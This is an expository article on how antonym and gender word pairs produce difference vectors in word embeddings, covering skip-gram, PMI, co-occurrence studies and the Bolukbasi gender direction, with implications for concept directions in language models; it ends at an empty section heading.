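# Word Pairs and Concept Directions: What Antonyms and the Gender Direction in Word Embeddings Teach About Contrastive Directions in Language Models

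## Background on word vectors, differences and directions

A concept direction is a direction in a space of vectors that researchers take to represent a concept, such as warmth or gender. A vector is a list of numbers, which in language technology can represent a word. Researchers can measure how warm a word is by how far its vector extends in the warmth direction. They usually find such a direction by taking two opposite words, such as hot and cold, called the poles of the contrast, and subtracting one word's vector from the other's. The subtraction should cancel what the two words share and leave the contrast between them. Researchers now apply this method to the internal vectors of large language models, but it comes from work on word embeddings, which are older and simpler.

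### How a word gets its numbers

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that a program learns for a word from the contexts in which the word occurs. Word embeddings are based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace this idea to linguists of the 1950s, including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, and illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never seen the word before but finds it near mentions of garlic, rice and salty sauces can guess that it names a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" occur in similar contexts.

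The crudest way to put this into numbers is to count each word's neighbours, which gives every word a list of numbers as long as the vocabulary. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced skip-gram, which learns much shorter lists, typically of a few hundred numbers, by predicting a word's neighbours. The program gives every word a vector of random numbers and then reads through a large body of text. In the phrase "a tablespoon of apricot jam, a pinch", if the target is apricot and the window is two words on either side, the true neighbours are tablespoon, of, jam and a. For each true neighbour, the program also draws a few random words from the vocabulary, such as aardvark, as false neighbours. It then adjusts the vectors so that a simple classifier can tell the true neighbours from the false ones.

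Every word has two vectors during training, *w* for its role as target and *c* for its role as neighbour. The classifier's probability that a neighbour is real is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

where c·w is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Suppose apricot's target vector is (1, 0) and jam's neighbour vector is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0 and the probability is 0.5, too low for a true neighbour. With a step size of 0.1, the correction adds 0.05 times each vector to the other, which gives (1, 0.05) and (0.05, 1) and raises the dot product to 0.1. For a false neighbour the correction runs the other way and pushes the two apart. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, found that two to five false neighbours per true one can be enough when the training text is large.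 Nobody needs the classifier afterwards. The target vectors are the product.

This procedure can place two words close together even if they never occur side by side, as long as they have the same neighbours. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) describes how the vectors of words with similar contexts converge. Opposites tend to lie close together for this reason. Hot and cold, for example, both occur near water, weather and drinks, and *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for the high relatedness of that pair. Which words count as similar also depends partly on the width of the window, which the engineer chooses. Jurafsky and Martin report that with two words on either side, the nearest words to Hogwarts are other fictional schools, while with five they are Dumbledore and Malfoy.

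### Cosine, difference, projection

The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin give counts of how often words appear near each other in Wikipedia. Using only the counts for the neighbours "pie" and "computer", "cherry" has the vector (442, 2), "strawberry" (60, 0) and "information" (5, 3325). The cosine of "cherry" and "strawberry" is 1.00 to two decimals, although the counts for "cherry" are about seven times as large. The cosine of "cherry" and "information" is 0.006. Frequent words have longer count vectors, so the dot product would favour them if it were not divided by length. Many researchers first scale every vector to length 1, which makes the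 dot product equal to the cosine.

As an invented example, if hot is (5, 1) and cold is (2, −3), the difference vector, hot minus cold, is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing the difference vector by its length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). This direction is at an angle to both axes, as is normal in real embeddings, where the individual numbers in a vector have no clear interpretation.

The projection of a word onto this direction is the dot product of the two, one number with a sign:

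| Word | Vector | Projection on hot minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| hot | (5, 1) | 3.8 |
| soup | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Tuesday | (4, −3) | 0 |
| snow | (1, −2) | −1.0 |
| cold | (2, −3) | −1.2 |

The vector for "Tuesday" is long but perpendicular to the direction, so its projection is zero. The midpoint between "hot" and "cold" projects to 1.3 rather than zero, so a word that projects to 0.5 is closer to "cold" than to "hot" along this direction, even though its projection is positive.

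A more serious problem is that the difference vector includes every difference between the two words. "Hot" also means spicy, and "cold" is also an illness. If those meanings affect the two vectors, they also affect the direction, and a single subtraction cannot separate them from temperature.

That is one reason to use several pairs, but a researcher then has to combine many vectors into one direction, often by using principal components. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Take four vectors whose average is zero: (3, 4), (−3, −4), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their squared projections on (0.6, 0.8) add up to 50, and those on the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) add up to 2. The first component accounts for 50/52, or 96%, of the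 variation, so one direction summarises the set well. If the two sums had been equal, no direction would have summarised the set better than any other.

Principal components can also be used to plot vectors in two dimensions, as Mikolov and colleagues did with the first two components of 1000-dimensional vectors for countries and their capitals. The computation finds the direction of greatest spread without any information about what that direction means, and the researcher then decides to call it "warmth".

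### Which words count as opposites

The subtraction works best on two words that differ in only one respect, which is close to how linguists describe opposites. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) adopts the linguist Alan Cruse's observation that opposites tend to share many properties but differ noticeably along one dimension of meaning. For example, a giant and a dwarf both eat, walk and think, but they differ in height.

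Opposites come in several kinds, which behave differently when used to build a direction. Gradable antonyms such as hot–cold or long–short name regions of a scale, with room between them for words like lukewarm. Either-or opposites, which Cruse calls complementaries, divide a domain completely in two, so a creature that is not dead is alive. Converses, such as buyer and seller, describe the same relation from opposite sides. Mohammad and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort pairs into kinds and found that a large number of pairs had the properties of more than one. They list hot–cold as "disjoint" because some temperatures are neither hot nor cold. Cruse reserves the term antonym for gradable adjectives, but in everyday usage an antonym pair is any two words with opposite meanings on the same scale or dichotomy, including dead–alive.

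Definitional pairs are something else. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, who built a gender direction from them, describe them as pairs "whose definitions differ mainly in gender", such as she–he and mother–father. These are not antonyms in the ordinary sense. No scale runs from she to he with a lukewarm pronoun in the middle. Nor does "not she" amount to "he", since it could as well be it, they or I. Mother and father are two members of one category, parents, and what recommends them for subtraction is how much they share. (Some pairs fall under two headings: husband–wife is a relational opposite in Cruse's scheme and would also pass as a definitional pair for gender.)

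The distinction affects what a projection can mean. A researcher can reasonably expect tepid to fall between hot and cold on a hot–cold direction, and can check whether it does. Nurse also has a projection on a she–he direction, but the word has no gender by definition, so its projection can only measure an association in the training text.

### From rating scales to king and queen

Psychologists used opposites as the two ends of an axis of meaning before word embeddings existed. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood had people rate words on scales such as happy–sad and hard–soft. In 1957, he and his colleagues proposed that a word's meaning could be a point in a space with such scales as its axes, where the distance between points represents difference in meaning. They found three main dimensions of emotional meaning, now usually called valence (pleasantness), arousal (intensity) and dominance (degree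 of control). In the ratings that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, "courageous" has a valence of 8.0, an arousal of 5.5 and a dominance of 7.4, while "heartbreak" has 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. The two words differ widely in valence and dominance but are almost equal in arousal.

Osgood chose the opposites first, and human raters then supplied the positions of the words. An embedding model learns the positions from text, and the researcher has to look for the axis afterwards. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported that each relation between words has a characteristic difference vector, which they called an offset. For example, king minus man plus woman gives a vector very close to queen. This finding suggested that the axis might be easy to find.

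The equation can be read in two ways. In the first, *king* minus *man* is roughly *queen* minus *woman*, and the shared difference stands for royalty. *Predicting drug-gene relations via analogy tasks with word embeddings* (2024) gives this reading in formulas. In the second, *woman* minus *man* is roughly *queen* minus *king*, and the shared difference stands for gender, which effectively makes it a concept direction.

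Mikolov and colleagues turned such puzzles into a large test with 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. Skip-gram vectors reached 55% accuracy on the semantic questions and 59% on the syntactic ones, compared with 9% and 36% for vectors from an earlier recurrent network. One category in the test covers man–woman pairs such as brother–sister. Another is called "Opposite", but its printed examples, possibly–impossibly and ethical–unethical, differ only by a negating prefix. So the result that made offsets famous is far more relevant to gender pairs than to pairs like hot–cold.

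It is also weaker than it looks, because the search for the answer excludes the three words in the question. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) allowed those words as answers in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, accuracy on the same test fell from 0.74 to 0.21. In most of the failures, the method returned the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". This would happen if man were at (2, 1), woman at (2, 2), king at (8, 2) and queen at (7, 4). King minus man plus woman is then (8, 3), which is 1 unit from king and 1.4 units from queen. The offset from man to woman points roughly the right way, but it is too short to bring the result closer to queen than to king, so the method returns queen only if king is excluded.

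*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) extends this point to word pairs unrelated to gender. The best answer to "man is to apple as woman is to what?" is "apples", and the man–woman offset "solved" 76% of the singular–plural pairs in this way. A correct analogy is therefore poor evidence that the difference between two words encodes the intended concept, because the vectors for words like "apple" and "apples" may already be close together.

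### Hidden states and steering

The embeddings discussed so far give each word one fixed vector, so the rodent and the computer device share a single vector for "mouse". A language model instead splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. This vector is the hidden state, also called an activation vector, which Northeastern University's introduction to the subject defines as the state of the network at a particular layer and position. The word "cold" starts from the same vector in "a cold drink" and "she caught a cold", but the layers turn it into different hidden states because each layer mixes in information from the surrounding text.

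A researcher can change the text a language model produces by adding a direction to its hidden states while it runs. This is called steering, and directions among word vectors mostly can't be used this way. If a hidden state is (1, 2) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), adding five times the direction gives (4, 6), and the projection onto the direction rises from 2.2 to 7.2. If the direction represents warmth, the output should shift towards warm things. If it came from hot minus cold and also captured some spiciness, the output may shift towards spicy things too, such as chilli peppers.

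## Why words with opposite meanings lie close together

Finding a concept direction starts with subtracting one word's vector from another's, and opposites have very similar vectors. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* reports cosine similarities for a widely used set of 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors trained on Google News text. The similarity is 0.77 for "man" and "woman", which are each other's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, and 0.61 for "she" and "he". The average for 100,000 random word pairs is 0.13. Opposites may even be more alike than synonyms. *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model* (Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum, 2013) cites an earlier comparison by Mohammad and colleagues in which opposites had more similar contexts, on average, than synonyms did.

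### Same slots, same sentences

Writers use "hot" and "cold" in the same slots ("the water is too ___") and also together in one sentence. Both habits could place the words close together. Psychologists treated these habits as rival explanations of a different fact, that people answer "cold" when asked for the first word that "hot" brings to mind.

Susan Ervin-Tripp proposed the shared-slot explanation in the early 1960s, under the name "substitutability". On this account, a sentence that contains one word also brings to mind the others that would fit in its place. Charles and Miller (1989) argued against it in *Contexts of antonymous adjectives* because people were good at telling the contexts of antonyms apart. In the version of the test that Scheible and colleagues describe, readers saw sentences with the adjectives blanked out and decided which adjective belonged in each. They rarely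 confused antonyms, though they often confused synonyms.

Opposites can have much the same contexts for skip-gram even when a reader can tell which one fits a sentence. The reader uses the whole sentence, while skip-gram uses a few neighbouring words, one at a time. In "the soup was too ___, so she blew on it", the words "soup", "was", "too" and "so" fit both "hot" and "cold", and only "blew" indicates "hot".

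Scheible and colleagues tested which neighbouring words best distinguish antonyms from synonyms. They expected nouns to help little, since a man can be happy or unhappy, and verbs to help more, since a happy man laughs and an unhappy one cries. For 97 synonym pairs and 97 antonym pairs of German adjectives, they built separate vectors from the neighbouring nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a corpus of 880 million words. A classifier that used only the cosine between verb vectors told synonyms from antonyms with 66.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Verbs also gave the best result, 70.6%, when the test compared each adjective's synonym with its antonym and kept only contexts with nouns that both adjectives modify. Nouns reached 53.6% under the same conditions. The contexts of opposites therefore do differ, but only in a minority of the neighbouring words, which an ordinary embedding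 mixes with all the rest.

Charles and Miller favoured the other explanation, co-occurrence. Justeson and Katz, in *Co-occurrences of Antonymous Adjectives and Their Contexts*, tested it on the Brown Corpus, a million words of English text. "Hot" occurs as an adjective in 119 of the corpus's 54,717 sentences and "cold" in 136. If the two occurred independently, about 0.30 sentences would be expected to contain both (119 × 136 / 54,717), but Justeson and Katz found seven. Across 35 common antonym pairs, the opposites shared a sentence 8.6 times as often as expected by chance.

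However, the excess occurs in particular pairs of words, and opposite meaning alone doesn't produce it. According to Justeson and Katz, Charles and Miller found no substantial excess for pairs such as large–little and powerful–weak, whose words are opposite in meaning but aren't each other's usual partners. If "large" and "little" lie close together in an embedding, shared slots must be the main reason.

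Words of many kinds turn up together, so the next thing to establish was whether antonyms are special. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, compared them with other relations in 17.7 million sentences of contemporary American English. They took the pairs from WordNet, a hand-made database of word relations, and scored each pair with

G² = 2 Σ O log(O/E)

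where O is the observed number of sentences and E the number expected by chance. The sum runs over four cases: sentences with both words, only the first, only the second, or neither. A score above about 6.6 is significant at the 1% level. They also measured how many words separate the two members of a pair in a sentence.

| Word class | G², antonyms | G², synonyms | G², unrelated | Gap, antonyms | Gap, synonyms | Gap, unrelated |
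|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 11,144 | 628 | 19 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| Verbs | 915 | 164 | 7 | 18 | 25 | 50 |
| Adjectives | 2,309 | 120 | 9 | 14 | 17 | 25 |
| Adverbs | 1,471 | 128 | 14 | 11 | 20 | 27 |

Antonyms also scored higher than whole–part pairs (1,819 for nouns) and pairs of a general and a specific term (406 for nouns). Cao and colleagues warn that two pairs, man–woman and child–parent, raise the average for noun antonyms considerably, since both score above 100,000. The sample has only 97 noun antonyms, so those two pairs add more than 2,000 to the average. This is relevant to building a gender direction because man–woman is among the most strongly associated pairs in the study.

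The third measure was word order. The more frequent antonym is slightly more likely to come first. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average order score is 0.11 for adjectives and 0.29 for adverbs, which means the more frequent word comes first in about 56% of adjective cases and 64% of adverb cases. The order is stricter in fixed phrases, where Justeson and Katz found "good" before "bad" in all 16 of their cases. Skip-gram treats left and right neighbours alike, so this regularity leaves no direct trace in its vectors, but a language model that reads text in order could learn it.

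Sharing a sentence brings the vectors of two opposites together mostly indirectly. When "cold" is a neighbour of "hot", training raises the dot product of hot's target vector with cold's *neighbour* vector. Researchers compare the two target vectors, which this does not directly bring together. The stronger effect comes from the contexts that the words share when they appear in the same sentence. In "hot and cold water", for example, both adjectives have "water" as a neighbour. Excluding accidental co-occurrences, Justeson and Katz classified 219 co-occurrences of their 35 pairs and found that 63% placed the opposites in phrases that were otherwise identical, word for word. In 58 of the 219, a conjunction joined the two words. Among random pairs of adjectives, only 7% appeared in matching phrases. Justeson and Katz concluded that co-occurrence works largely through substitution, which makes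 the old dispute between the two explanations matter much less.

None of these studies measures how much each habit contributes to the cosine between opposites in a trained embedding. One could measure this by deleting every sentence that contains both opposites and training again. Shared slots probably account for most of the cosine. In the Brown Corpus, only about one in 15 sentences with the rarer word also contains its opposite, so more than 90% of that word's contexts would remain after the deletion.

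### What the subtraction leaves

If opposites share most of their contexts, subtracting one from the other should remove the shared part, and a result about skip-gram makes it possible to say exactly how. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which numbers the training procedure aims for. The dot product of a target vector *w* and a neighbour vector *c* approaches the pointwise mutual information of the two words, minus a constant:

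w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Here k is the number of false neighbours per true one. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] = log [ p(c|w) / p(c) ]

where p(c|w) is the probability that a neighbour of *w* is the word *c*. Now take two target words and subtract. The terms log p(c) and log k appear in both and drop out:

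(w₁ − w₂)·c = log [ p(c|w₁) / p(c|w₂) ]

The difference vector therefore holds, for every possible neighbour, the logarithm of a ratio. A neighbour that is equally common around both words has a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of 0. Some invented counts for hot and cold show the effect:

| Neighbour | Per 1,000 neighbours of "hot" | Per 1,000 neighbours of "cold" | Ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
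| weather | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| summer | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1.8 |
| ice | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| sauce | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1.8 |

"Weather" is the most common neighbour of both words, and the subtraction removes it completely. "Summer" and "ice" remain with opposite signs, as they should in a temperature direction. But "sauce" scores exactly as high as "summer", so the difference also includes the spicy sense of "hot".

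Real counts show the same pattern. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) bases another embedding method on this ratio and illustrates it with "ice" and "steam". "Solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. "Water", which is related to both words, has a ratio of 1.36, and "fashion", which is related to neither, has 0.96. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 2.2, −2.5, 0.3 and −0.04. So a context word can cancel either because it is equally related to both words or because it is related to neither.

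Trained vectors only approximate the formula, which holds exactly only when the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair of words at once. Levy and Goldberg found that, with five false neighbours per true one, skip-gram vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 39% at 100 dimensions, 36% at 500 and 7% at 1,000. Training also allows larger errors for rare combinations than for frequent ones, so the entry for "weather" will be more reliable than the one for "sauce". And if "sauce" never occurs near "cold", the ratio is infinite, and vectors of finite length cannot reproduce it.

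Another gap is that the derivation covers the dot product of the difference vector with neighbour vectors, whereas researchers project the target vectors of other words, such as "soup" or "nurse", onto the difference vector. The two measures usually agree, because a word that occurs among summery words should itself end up near them. But Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that skip-gram gives words with similar contexts a high dot product.

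### How much of a word lies along the difference

The cosines at the start of the section allow a rough measure of what survives. Let **a** and **b** be two vectors of length 1 with cosine c. The squared length of their difference is

|**a** − **b**|² = 1 + 1 − 2c = 2(1 − c)

Since **a**·(**a** − **b**) is 1 − c, the projection of **a** onto the direction of the difference is

(1 − c) / √(2(1 − c)) = √((1 − c)/2)

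The projection for **b** is the same with a minus sign. Squaring either projection gives (1 − c)/2, the fraction of each word's squared length that lies along the difference. The remaining (1 + c)/2 lies along the midpoint of the two words, and this component is the same for both.

| Pair | Cosine | Share along the difference | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| man–woman | 0.77 | 11.5% | 88.5% |
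| she–he | 0.61 | 19.5% | 80.5% |
| two words with the random-pair average | 0.13 | 43.5% | 56.5% |

By this measure, almost nine tenths of "man" is shared with "woman". The remaining 11.5% is still a lot for a single direction, since the average direction in a 300-dimensional space would account for a third of one percent. But it is that large because the direction is defined by the two words themselves, and any pair would give a similar result.

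The closeness that makes opposites suitable for subtraction also makes the result of a single subtraction noisy. Every vector contains some error from the accidents of the training text, and subtraction cancels only what two vectors share. If each vector has length 1, 5% of its squared length is error, and the errors are unrelated, they add up to 0.10 in the squared length of the difference. For man–woman, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, that total squared length is only 2 × (1 − 0.77) = 0.46, so error makes up 22% of it. For a pair at the random average of 0.13, the same error would make up 6% of a squared length of 1.74. It would therefore be surprising if two gender pairs gave exactly the same direction.

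### Why minus hot is not cold

The vector for cold is closer to the vector for hot than to minus hot, the hot vector with its signs reversed, so reversing a word's vector does not give the vector of its opposite. With the invented vectors used earlier, (5, 1) for hot and (2, −3) for cold, the cosine of cold with hot is 0.38, and its cosine with minus hot is −0.38. Cold is 5 units from hot and 7.3 units from minus hot.

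Reversing the signs of the vector for hot does not give the vector for cold, because it also reverses everything the two words have in common. If **m** is the midpoint of the two vectors and **d** is their difference, then hot is **m** + **d**/2 and cold is **m** − **d**/2. Going from hot to cold means reversing **d** and keeping **m** the same. Reversing all the signs of hot gives −**m** − **d**/2, which reverses **m** as well. A word with that vector would rarely appear in contexts involving weather, water or drinks, where cold fits well.

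In *A Multitask Objective to Inject Lexical Contrast into Distributional Semantics*, Pham, Lazaridou and Baroni (2015) represented "not" as a matrix, which is more flexible than a minus sign. They fitted it to about 4,000 antonym pairs from WordNet so that it would turn any adjective's vector into the vector of its antonym. On held-out pairs, the nearest of some 10,000 adjectives to the output was the right antonym only 2% of the time. The fitted matrix was close to the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, so the nearest neighbour of "not hot" was typically "hot". Presumably the differences for hot–cold, long–short and the rest point in so many directions that the single matrix that fits them best changes almost nothing. Skip-gram vectors have no general "opposite" operation, so a researcher who wants a temperature direction has to build it from temperature words.

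### What a close pair does to analogies

The same closeness undermines analogies of the form "man is to x as woman is to what?", which are solved by adding woman minus man to x. For vectors of length 1, this offset has a length of only 0.68. If it is perpendicular to x, the result still has a cosine of 0.83 with x. The nearest word will then usually be x itself or, if x is excluded, one of its close neighbours. This fits the drop in accuracy that Nissim and colleagues found when they stopped excluding x.

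*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* notes that as the vector for "woman" approaches the vector for "man", x minus man plus woman approaches x. Its test with pairs such as apple–apples, described earlier, covered 550 word pairs unrelated to gender. The two words in a pair have an average cosine similarity of 0.62, and adding the man–woman offset to the first word led to the second for 22% of all the pairs.

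The paper applies the argument to the best-known example, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" have a cosine of 0.50, far above the random average. By this argument, "homemaker" appears because its vector is similar to that of "computer programmer", and the similarity itself may be noise, since neither term is common. The method that produced the example also selects for similarity, because it accepts only pairs of words whose vectors are at most a distance of 1 apart. For vectors of length 1, that means a cosine of at least 0.5.

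This is a good argument against taking the example as proof of bias, but it proves less than the paper claims. For vectors of length 1, the standard search ranks each candidate y by

y·x + (y·woman − y·man)

The first term is a word's similarity to "computer programmer". A word with a cosine of 0.7 to "computer programmer" scores 0.2 higher on this term than "homemaker" does. "Homemaker" can only beat that word if its second term, which measures how much closer a word is to "woman" than to "man", is larger by more than 0.2. Similarity alone would explain the answer only if no eligible word were closer to "computer programmer" than "homemaker" is. That seems unlikely, because the cosine between the two is only 0.50, lower than the average for the 550 unrelated pairs. So the man–woman difference probably did help to pick the word, but we can't tell from the analogy whether it did so through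 gender or through some accident in two noisy vectors.

### Pushing opposites apart

The closeness of opposites is a defect for many applications. For example, a search engine that treats "safe" and "dangerous" as nearly equivalent will return the wrong documents. Engineers have mostly responded by adding a thesaurus to the training text.

Pham and colleagues trained skip-gram both to predict neighbouring words and to keep each word closer to its WordNet synonyms than to its antonyms, by a fixed margin. They measured success by the probability that a random synonym pair has a higher cosine than a random antonym pair, where 0.5 is chance. For adjectives, plain skip-gram scored 0.62, and the added task raised this to 0.78. When they removed the test words from the thesaurus data and retrained, the score fell to 0.66, so only a quarter of the gain extended to words without thesaurus entries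 of their own.

*Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym–Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) applies the contrast to one context at a time. For each neighbour of a word, training moves the word closer to synonyms that also occur with that neighbour and further from antonyms that do. The reasoning is that only some contexts distinguish opposites. In the paper's example, "conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms, "rumor" occurs with "informal" and its synonyms, and "issue" occurs with both groups. Training with 38,423 antonym pairs and 363,309 synonym pairs raised the same score from 0.64 to 0.90 for adjectives, from 0.65 to 0.81 for verbs and from 0.66 to 0.72 for nouns. It also improved agreement with human ratings of similarity, from a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.59. The paper doesn't repeat the test with the relevant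 thesaurus entries removed, so it's hard to say how much of this improvement would carry over to new words.

Other methods adjust the vectors after training. The best known method that pushes antonyms apart and pulls synonyms together is counter-fitting, which Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016. Pham and colleagues point out that this kind of adjustment changes only the words in the thesaurus. Antonyms can also be pushed too far apart. When Pham and colleagues imitated an earlier method that moves antonyms as far apart as possible, the embedding's agreement with human judgements of relatedness dropped by 25%.

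Such vectors would make the difference between hot and cold longer, but they might also blur the distinction between one concept and another. Pham and colleagues plotted 20 adjectives of size and weight from their adjusted space and found that "big", "long" and "heavy" had gathered in one group and "little", "short" and "light" in another. They call this a very nice property, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to measure weight separately from length, because the differences heavy–light and long–short would then point in similar directions. A two-dimensional plot of 20 words is weak evidence, but the risk is real, because a thesaurus that marks pairs as opposites without saying in what respect provides no training signal to keep the scales apart.

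### Is the distinction already there?

Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, argue that ordinary embeddings already contain the information needed to tell opposites from synonyms, which all these remedies assume is missing. They left the embeddings unchanged and trained a small neural network to map the vectors into a new space where synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. No word in the 65,292 training pairs appeared in the 14,788 test pairs, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising words. A separate classifier told synonyms from antonyms with an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.73 on the original vectors, depending on the embedding, and 0.75 to 0.88 on the mapped ones.

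That is strong evidence that the information is present, and it agrees with what Scheible and colleagues found in neighbouring verbs. The exact figures are less trustworthy. Samenko and colleagues don't report the proportion of antonyms in the test set, so it is unclear how far 0.65 is above guessing. Some of the labels are also odd. Their data list mother–father as synonyms, so placing the two far apart counts as an error, while the WordNet pairs that Cao and colleagues used list man–woman as antonyms. Definitional pairs for gender evidently don't fit either category well.

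The thesaurus methods start from the observation that *cosine* fails to separate opposites from synonyms, and Samenko and colleagues accept this, so the two camps disagree less than it seems. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) found that synonym pairs and antonym pairs have similar distributions of cosines in both word2vec and recent OpenAI text embeddings. Logistic regression, which can only draw a flat boundary, classified the pairs with an accuracy of 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. After a nonlinear projection to two dimensions, a small neural network reached an accuracy of up to 0.97.

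Luisto's score of 0.97 is not comparable to that of a classifier tested on entirely new pairs, because the projection included the test pairs, though without their labels. Logistic regression may have failed for a reason that has little to do with opposites. Luisto used difference vectors, and if the order within a pair is arbitrary, swapping the words reverses the sign of the difference and puts it on the other side of a flat boundary through the origin. Repeated words can also raise scores. Among the earlier results Luisto lists, one recent classifier scores 0.90 when training and test pairs may share words and 0.79 when they may not.

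Without a flat boundary, no single direction separates opposites from synonyms in general. But a concept direction from cold to hot only has to capture one contrast, and these results don't rule it out.

Language models' hidden states depend on context, so they can hold more information about how two words relate than word embeddings do. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, put pairs of words into neutral sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad" and ran them through three models. They then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to identify from the hidden states whether the two words were synonyms, antonyms, a general and a specific term (in either order), or unrelated. They tested the probes on words not seen in training. In all three models, antonyms were the easiest relation to identify and synonyms the hardest. At the best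 layer, accuracy for antonyms was 0.68 in Pythia-70M, 0.73 in GPT-2 and 0.98 in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. For synonyms it was 0.49, 0.54 and 0.74, in the same order.

Diera and Scherp also intervened on the hidden states using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They picked the features that mattered most to the probe. Adding the antonym features to Llama's hidden states for sentences about unrelated words raised the share that the probe assigned to antonymy by 79 percentage points. Removing them from the hidden states for sentences about antonyms changed the probe's answer from antonymy to something else in 62% of cases. The experiment didn't test whether these interventions would change the text that Llama writes.

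It is less clear what the probe detects. Each test sentence contains both words, and Cao and colleagues warn that a model may do well on antonyms by relying on how often they share a sentence in the training text. If the hidden state encoded only that two words often occur together, the probe could easily recognise antonyms without any representation of opposition. Synonyms share sentences much less often, so they would be harder to recognise, and Diera and Scherp did find them harder than antonyms.

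They also measured plain cosines between the words, without the sentences around them. In GPT-2 and Llama, the cosines after the first layer were close to 1 and nearly identical for synonyms, antonyms and random pairs. By the formula for shares, two hidden states with a cosine of 0.99 would each have 0.5% of their squared length along the difference between them, compared with 11.5% for "man" and "woman" in the older vectors.

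## How the gender direction was built from ten word pairs

One pair of words gives a noisy direction, so Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs. Later researchers have often copied their word lists. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) surveyed 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and found that seven reused words from earlier bias research, with Bolukbasi and colleagues among the most popular sources. Researchers who also copy the method can easily get one step of the computation badly wrong.

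### The embedding and the ten pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the Google News vectors, which cover 3 million words and phrases in 300 dimensions. They took the 50,000 most frequent entries and discarded any that contained capitals, digits or punctuation or had 20 or more characters, which left 26,377. They scaled every vector to length 1. The squared distance between a word *w* and "she" is then 2 − 2(w·she), so *w* is closer to "she" than to "he" exactly when w·(she − he) is positive, meaning that *w* has a positive projection on she − he.

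For their first experiments they used only she–he. They preferred it to woman–man because the pronouns are frequent and have fewer other senses. "Man" can also mean humankind, or be an exclamation ("oh man!") or a verb ("man the station"). She–he has another advantage, which they don't mention. "She" and "he" are less alike than "woman" and "man" (a cosine of 0.61 against 0.77), so their difference is longer and the same amount of error matters less. In the earlier estimate, error made up 22% of the squared length of woman minus man. The same error makes up only 13% for she minus he.

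To check that each of the ten pairs captured what people mean by gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, such as "menswear" and "waitress", and for words that are stereotypically male or female, such as "football" and "sewing". They kept the 50 most frequent suggestions of each kind for each gender. They then used each pair to classify these words as male or female, according to which member of the pair the word was closer to. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

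| Pair | Definitional words | Stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Each figure comes from 100 words, so a gap of two or three points between pairs means little. Mary–John stands out because it scores only 75% on definitional words but 87% on stereotyped ones, perhaps because a name has no definition and the contexts of "Mary" mostly reflect what newspapers write about particular women. Female–male, the pair that names the concept, also stands out because it has the lowest score of the ten on stereotyped words.

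The test also shows that these pairs don't separate the meaning of gender from stereotypes about it, because stereotyped words can be classified with she–he almost as accurately as definitional ones. This suited Bolukbasi and colleagues, who wanted to measure stereotypes, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a direction for gender alone.

### Why the ten differences disagree

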